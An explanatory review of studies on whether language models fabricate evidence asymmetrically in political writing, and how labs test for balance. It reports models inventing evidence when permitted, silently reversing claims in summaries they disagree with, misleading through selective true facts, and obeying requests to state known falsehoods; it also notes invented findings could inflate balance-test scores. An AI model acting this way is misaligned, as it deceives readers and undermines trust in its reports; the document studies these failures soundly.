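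The study didn't count false claims by side or have the models argue for a side, so it doesn't show whether balanced documents would equalize error rates in op-eds. But the same method could help test the disfavored-side view. If a model had the same number of good documents for each side and still invented more evidence for the side it disfavored, a shortage of evidence would be a much weaker explanation.

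### Errors that remain with the documents in the prompt

In the drift experiment, the models were given the article, and most of their errors still favored the left. Giving a model the source can reduce the number of errors without changing the share that favors one side. Suppose a model makes 200 errors without the article, 130 of which favor the left, and 60 errors with it, 39 of which favor the left. The left-favoring share is 65% in both cases.

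Wang and colleagues didn't test the models without the articles, so their results don't show how many errors the articles prevented. But the most and least accurate models had a similar share of left-leaning errors, which suggests that a model's accuracy can be independent of the direction of its errors. The doubts about the classifier and the missing baseline apply here too, so it remains uncertain whether the errors lean left.

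The errors that remain after grounding also seem to be of a different kind. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's NotebookLM up to 300 news articles, legal documents and academic papers about the US attempt to ban TikTok. They asked five questions, ranging from broad (the main arguments for a ban) to narrow (particular court cases).

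Of the 40 answers, 12 (30%) contained at least one hallucination. The rate was 40% for both ChatGPT and Gemini but 13% for NotebookLM, which cites passages from the documents. The three products differ in many ways, so the citations may not be the reason for NotebookLM's lower rate. The sample was small, and one person judged all the answers.

A few of the errors were made-up quotations, but in most, the models overreached by adding confident descriptions of a document's intended audience or reporting someone's opinion as if it were true. For example, one model presented a senator's opinion from a hearing as a fact about TikTok's dangers.

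Errors like this can favor a side. If an answer drops "the senator argued" from a warning about TikTok, it strengthens the case for a ban without inventing a fact. A model that dropped such attributions more often for views it favored would produce lopsided errors even from balanced documents. Hagar and colleagues didn't record which side each error helped, so whether this happens is unknown.

Models sometimes go further and change what a document claims. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 940 pairs of documents. The documents in each pair were identical except for the main claim, which agreed with what models believe in one and contradicted it in the other. Each document presented its claim as the conclusion of a large study. The researchers asked 22 model versions for summaries and counted a summary as faithful if it reported the claim unchanged,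 with or without a separate disclaimer.

Every model was less faithful to the documents it disagreed with. The difference ranged from 3.8 percentage points to 32.3, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 showing the largest. Some models replaced the claim with its opposite without saying so. On safety-related subjects, such as health misinformation and social bias, the large open model Tulu 3 70B did this in 6% of its summaries after training on example answers, and in 47% after it was also trained on preferences. Claude instead refused to summarize nearly half of the documents on these subjects, which a reader would notice.

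This is weaker evidence than it first appears that models twist their sources toward the conclusions they favor, because most of the disagreements were about false or harmful claims. The researchers included political and moral documents as a control, expecting models to have no confident belief about them, and found almost no difference between the two versions. When asked directly for a summary, every model was faithful to at least 86.6% of the documents in this group, which also covered unsettled science. Claude was faithful to only 31% when told to reason first, partly because it treated documents as fictional or hypothetical. These results don't show that models rewrite political documents to suit their own side.

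The results might still matter for disputes that depend on a factual claim. If a model is confident that minimum-wage increases don't reduce employment, it might soften or reverse the finding of a study that showed job losses, even when the columnist has supplied the study. A checker that compares the op-ed with the study would mark the change as false, but one that compares it with the wider evidence might mark it as an improvement if the study was wrong.

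## Whether balanced or truth-only prompts remove the asymmetry

A columnist who has no documents to give the model can still ask it to cover both sides, use only accurate facts, or rely on stories and comparisons instead of facts.

Asking for both sides changes which claims the model has to make. Insisting on accuracy keeps the same assignment but forbids invention, which helps only if the model can identify which of its claims are false. Forbidding facts removes the demand for evidence, so if that demand is what leads models to invent evidence, false claims should decrease on both sides.

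### Telling the model to use only accurate facts

The best evidence is about the accuracy instruction. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, such as the idea that the government sprays chemicals from planes to control people's behavior. Only people who rated their belief in the theory between 25 and 75 on a scale of 0 to 100 took part. A chatbot then argued for or against the theory, with the side chosen at random, and participants rated their belief again.

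The first three experiments used GPT-4o. For the first, the researchers removed nearly all of the model's safeguards through extra training; for the second, they used the standard version. The prompts in both experiments explicitly allowed the model to invent evidence. The third experiment also used the standard version, but its prompt dropped that permission and required "accurate and truthful arguments".

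As in the election experiments, a Perplexity model scored the claims from 0 to 100. The researchers counted a claim as false if it scored below 40. The table covers only claims that supported the assigned side.

| GPT-4o version and prompt | Change in belief, arguing for | Change in belief, arguing against | False claims, arguing for | False claims, arguing against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed, invention allowed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
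| Standard, invention allowed | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Standard, accurate claims only | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

The accuracy prompt removed most of the asymmetry but not all of it. When the standard model was allowed to invent evidence, it was about equally persuasive in both directions, but false claims were five times as common when it argued for the conspiracy. The accuracy prompt reduced that gap from about 18 percentage points to 2. It also reduced the gap in average accuracy scores from 19.5 points (67.5 for the conspiracy, 87.0 against) to 4.3 (85.6 for, 89.9 against).

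Adding "use only accurate facts" to her request would probably help the columnist less than the drop suggests. The third prompt demanded accuracy and also withdrew the second prompt's permission to invent. An ordinary request for an op-ed contains neither the demand nor the permission, and the experiments didn't include one.

The model also argued for the conspiracy less often under the accuracy prompt. It failed to do so when assigned to in 14.8% of conversations, often because it began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. It almost never failed to argue against the conspiracy when assigned to. If the assignments it abandoned were the hardest ones, the 5.9% error rate is too low for the whole set, but probably not by much. If false claims had made up 22.8% of the model's case in those conversations, as they did in the second experiment, the overall rate would have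 been about 8%.

The accuracy prompt hardly reduced the number of checkable claims about the theory, which averaged 12.6 per conversation in the second experiment and 12.0 in the third. If the model had invented evidence only because it had run out of real evidence, we would expect it to make far fewer claims when told not to invent any. It seems to have had real evidence that it hadn't been using. However, these averages combine both sides, so the number of claims supporting the conspiracies may have fallen more than the averages show.

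Accurate claims could still mislead people. Even under the accuracy prompt, belief in the conspiracies rose by 4.6 points. In the second experiment, the quarter of pro-conspiracy conversations with the highest accuracy scores raised belief by 11.5 points, nearly as much as the average pro-conspiracy conversation. Costello and colleagues call this "paltering", or using true statements to create a false impression. An op-ed written under an accuracy instruction could mislead readers in the same way.

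### Newer models with permission to invent

In the fourth experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 1,272 people to one of four newer models, with standard safeguards and a prompt that again allowed the model to make things up.

| Model | Tried to argue for the conspiracy | False claims when arguing for it | Change in belief when assigned to argue for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
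| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

Three of the four models made false claims far more often than GPT-4o had under the same kind of prompt. These models are more capable than GPT-4o, so a lack of knowledge is an unlikely explanation. They may be more thorough in following an instruction to make things up. The researchers didn't give them the accuracy prompt, which might have worked as well on them as it did on GPT-4o.

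By contrast, when GPT-5.2 was told to promote a conspiracy theory, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and refused outright in 15.6%, so participants ended up believing the theory less.

Resistance of this kind doesn't necessarily grow as models improve. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which describes the company's tests of these models, reports that Mythos 5.1 is more likely than other recent Claude models to obey instructions to state something it knows is false, if the falsehood seems fairly harmless.

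### From conspiracies to disputed questions

Refusing to argue for one side is reasonable when that side is false. A fact-check rated 91% of the participants' conspiracy theories false and 2% true. But a model that wrote op-eds for the minimum wage increase and refused to write them against it would not be neutral, even though it would make no errors for the side it refused.

These experiments also can't isolate a preference effect, because the side the models presumably disfavored had much the weaker case.

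Conspiracy theories may also be unusually easy for an accuracy prompt to handle. Many web pages explain why the popular ones are wrong, so a model can often recognize a false claim about them. There are no such pages about an invented survey of 1,400 restaurant owners, and an instruction to be accurate doesn't tell the model the real figures. The instruction could still help if it made the model leave out claims it was unsure of.

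Disputed questions should be easier in another way. Both sides of the minimum-wage debate have some real evidence, so a model could follow the accuracy prompt and still argue its assigned side.

No published study seems to have prompted a model to be accurate while arguing each side of a question and then counted the false claims. In the election and ballot experiments by Lin and colleagues, the political prompts never explicitly prohibited false statements. Only the prompt for the comparison group did, and in that group the chatbot argued that cats are better than dogs.

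### Forbidding facts and other changes to the prompt

Lin and colleagues did vary other instructions in Canada and Poland. One version of the prompt told the chatbot not to use facts, evidence or reasoned argument. In Poland, they also tried one version that barred it from tailoring messages to the participant and another that omitted the style advice, including the instruction to be "fact-based".

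The table shows how much lower messages for the more right-wing candidate scored for accuracy, calculated from the published regressions.

| Prompt | Canada: gap for Poilievre (points) | Poland: gap for Nawrocki (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.2 | 6.3 |
| No facts | 7.2 | 5.2 |
| No tailoring to the participant | – | 11.7 |
| No advice about style | – | 7.0 |

Forbidding facts more than tripled the gap in Canada. The average score fell from about 82 to 80 for messages supporting Carney, and from about 80 to 72 for those supporting Poilievre. In Poland, almost the same prompt made no reliable difference. The estimate is a reduction of 1.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a reduction of 3.7 to an increase of 1.3. The mix of models and the candidates differed between the countries, and either could explain the different results.

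The Canadian scores for no-facts messages probably didn't measure invented evidence. One published message compared Carney to a ship's captain and a skilled gardener, and another praised Poilievre for "charting a new course through turbulent waters". Neither contains a statistic or a source, so the checker must have been scoring something else, perhaps whether general praise of the candidate was reasonable. If a seven-point gap can appear between messages like these, gaps of two to six points under the standard prompt are weak evidence that the model invented more for one side. For the same reason, the Canadian result doesn't clearly count against the demand view, even though removing the demand for evidence should have left less room for errors.

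The gap in Poland nearly doubled when the chatbot couldn't tailor its messages. Under the standard prompt, it received the participant's own account of the issue and of the candidates' views. Without tailoring, it had to pick topics itself, which should have helped because it could choose those on which each candidate had the strongest case. The average score for messages supporting Trzaskowski rose slightly, from about 82 to 83, but the average for those supporting Nawrocki fell from about 75 to 71.

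One possible reason is that the models knew less about Nawrocki and relied on the participants for material. In the published examples, the message for Trzaskowski cites his record as mayor of Warsaw, while the one for Nawrocki names no achievement and makes general claims, such as that he avoids extremes. This explanation would fit the idea that errors come from a shortage of true evidence, but there is only one published example for each candidate, and these may not be typical.

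Omitting the advice about style made no reliable difference. In the Massachusetts ballot question, the prompt didn't mention facts and the two sides were equally accurate. The missing instruction probably doesn't explain this, because a prompt that didn't mention facts still produced a gap of about seven points in Poland.

### Asking for balance

Asking a model for balance can make its answers look less partisan. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall found in a survey that Americans saw most models as left-leaning. When the researchers prompted models to take a neutral stance, Harrison reports, people rated the new answers as less biased and of higher quality, and were more willing to trust them. For example, one of Google's models answered a question about the death penalty by presenting strong arguments from both sides and noting that there was no consensus.

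But people can't tell from an answer's tone whether its facts are real. An answer that cites one invented study for each side may look neutral, and an accurate answer can look biased if most of the evidence favors one side. Hall similarly notes that an answer users consider neutral may be factually wrong, and that a correct one may not seem neutral to them. The survey therefore shows that a neutral prompt changes how people perceive an answer, but not whether it changes the number of false claims for each side.

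A balanced answer may also contain as many invented findings as two one-sided answers, since a model that has to list ten findings for each side can still run out of real ones for one side. Asking for a brief overview of both sides would avoid this problem, but only because it asks for less evidence.

### How Anthropic tests for balance

AI companies now test their models for political balance before release. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, mostly from US politics. The prompts in each pair make the same request from opposing sides, such as an essay defending the Democrats' approach to health care and one defending the Republicans'. This is close to the comparison needed to answer the op-ed question.

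Claude Sonnet 4.5 then compares the two responses. It can choose one as better or rate them as similarly helpful, and a pair counts as even-handed if it gives "similarly helpful" a probability above 50%. Separate scores cover refusals and how often a response acknowledges opposing views.

| Model | Results published | Pairs rated even-handed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | November 2025 | 97% |
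| Grok 4 | November 2025 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | November 2025 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | November 2025 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | November 2025 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | November 2025 | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | April 2026 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 95% |

The April scores come from Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026). The November comparison wasn't entirely equal, because the Claude models had instructions to be even-handed in their system prompt (the text that precedes every conversation), while GPT-5 and Gemini had no system prompt.

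The test does not check whether the evidence is real. Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, which documents the method, has the grader judge arguments by their persuasiveness and evidence, including "reputable statistics" and expert testimony. Accuracy is a criterion only for explanations, analysis and advice, and the documentation describes no step for looking up claims even in those cases. An invented statistic that sounds reputable could therefore count as much as a real one.

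Inventing evidence could even raise a model's score. Suppose a model writes an op-ed for the wage increase with ten real findings and one against it with eight real findings and two invented ones. The op-eds look equally well supported, so the grader may well rate the pair as even-handed. Without the invented findings, the second op-ed would have looked thinner and the pair might have failed. How often this happens is unknown, but a model could score 95% and still make errors at very different rates on the two sides.

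Using a different grader doesn't solve this problem, because both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared how well supported the responses looked. The two agreed on 92% of a sample of pairs, compared with 85% agreement in a similar test with human graders, but most pairs were even-handed, so two graders would often agree by chance. The appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair in which one side had noticeably better arguments and evidence, while Claude rejected it.

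More recent results show why balance and accuracy need separate scores. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reports that the model is more even-handed than Opus 4.8, mainly on tasks that ask it to argue for a position. Opus 4.8 was more likely to develop one side more fully or attach disclaimers to only one. In a different test, Opus 5 was more accurate overall but hallucinated factual claims slightly more often. Anthropic doesn't report which side of any dispute those false claims helped, so Opus 5's more balanced persuasive essays could contain more invented claims for one side, both or neither.

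### How OpenAI tests for balance

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions. It covers 100 topics, each with five versions that range from emotionally charged liberal wording through neutral wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. GPT-5 thinking, a version of GPT-5 that reasons before answering, scores each response from 0 to 1 on five kinds of bias:

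- dismissing the user's political viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than another when the user hasn't asked for a one-sided answer
- refusing political questions without good reason

GPT-5's bias scores were about 30% lower than those of earlier OpenAI models, the worst of which was o3, with an overall score of 0.138. Charged liberal questions pushed the models further from neutrality than charged conservative ones did. This difference concerns the side the user takes rather than the side the model favors, and it could reflect the models' tendency to go along with the user.

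None of the five categories in OpenAI's test covers false claims. OpenAI notes that an answer can be biased "even when individual facts are correct", but a calm answer that covers both sides may also contain made-up figures for one of them. The category for uneven coverage exempts requests for a one-sided answer, which would include the columnist's op-ed. OpenAI also left web search out of the test, so the results don't cover bias in which sources ChatGPT finds.

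### Adding a fact-check to the balance tests

Both companies test factual accuracy separately from balance, and their published descriptions don't mention a test that combines the two. A combined test would be fairly simple. Evaluators could run the paired prompts, extract the factual claims from each response, check them without knowing which model wrote them, and report the share that were false for each side.

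Anthropic has published its prompts, so outside researchers could do this too. The 1,350 pairs cover 150 topics and nine types of task, which works out to one pair per topic for each type, or about 150 essays per side for each type. Detecting a four-point preference effect by comparing two models with opposite leanings would take about 130 essays per side from each model, so a single type would provide slightly more than enough. Checking the essays is also feasible at that scale, since Costello and colleagues used software to check 95,707 claims in their first three experiments.

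The harder part is finding a second model that favors the opposite side, which researchers would still need to isolate the preference effect.
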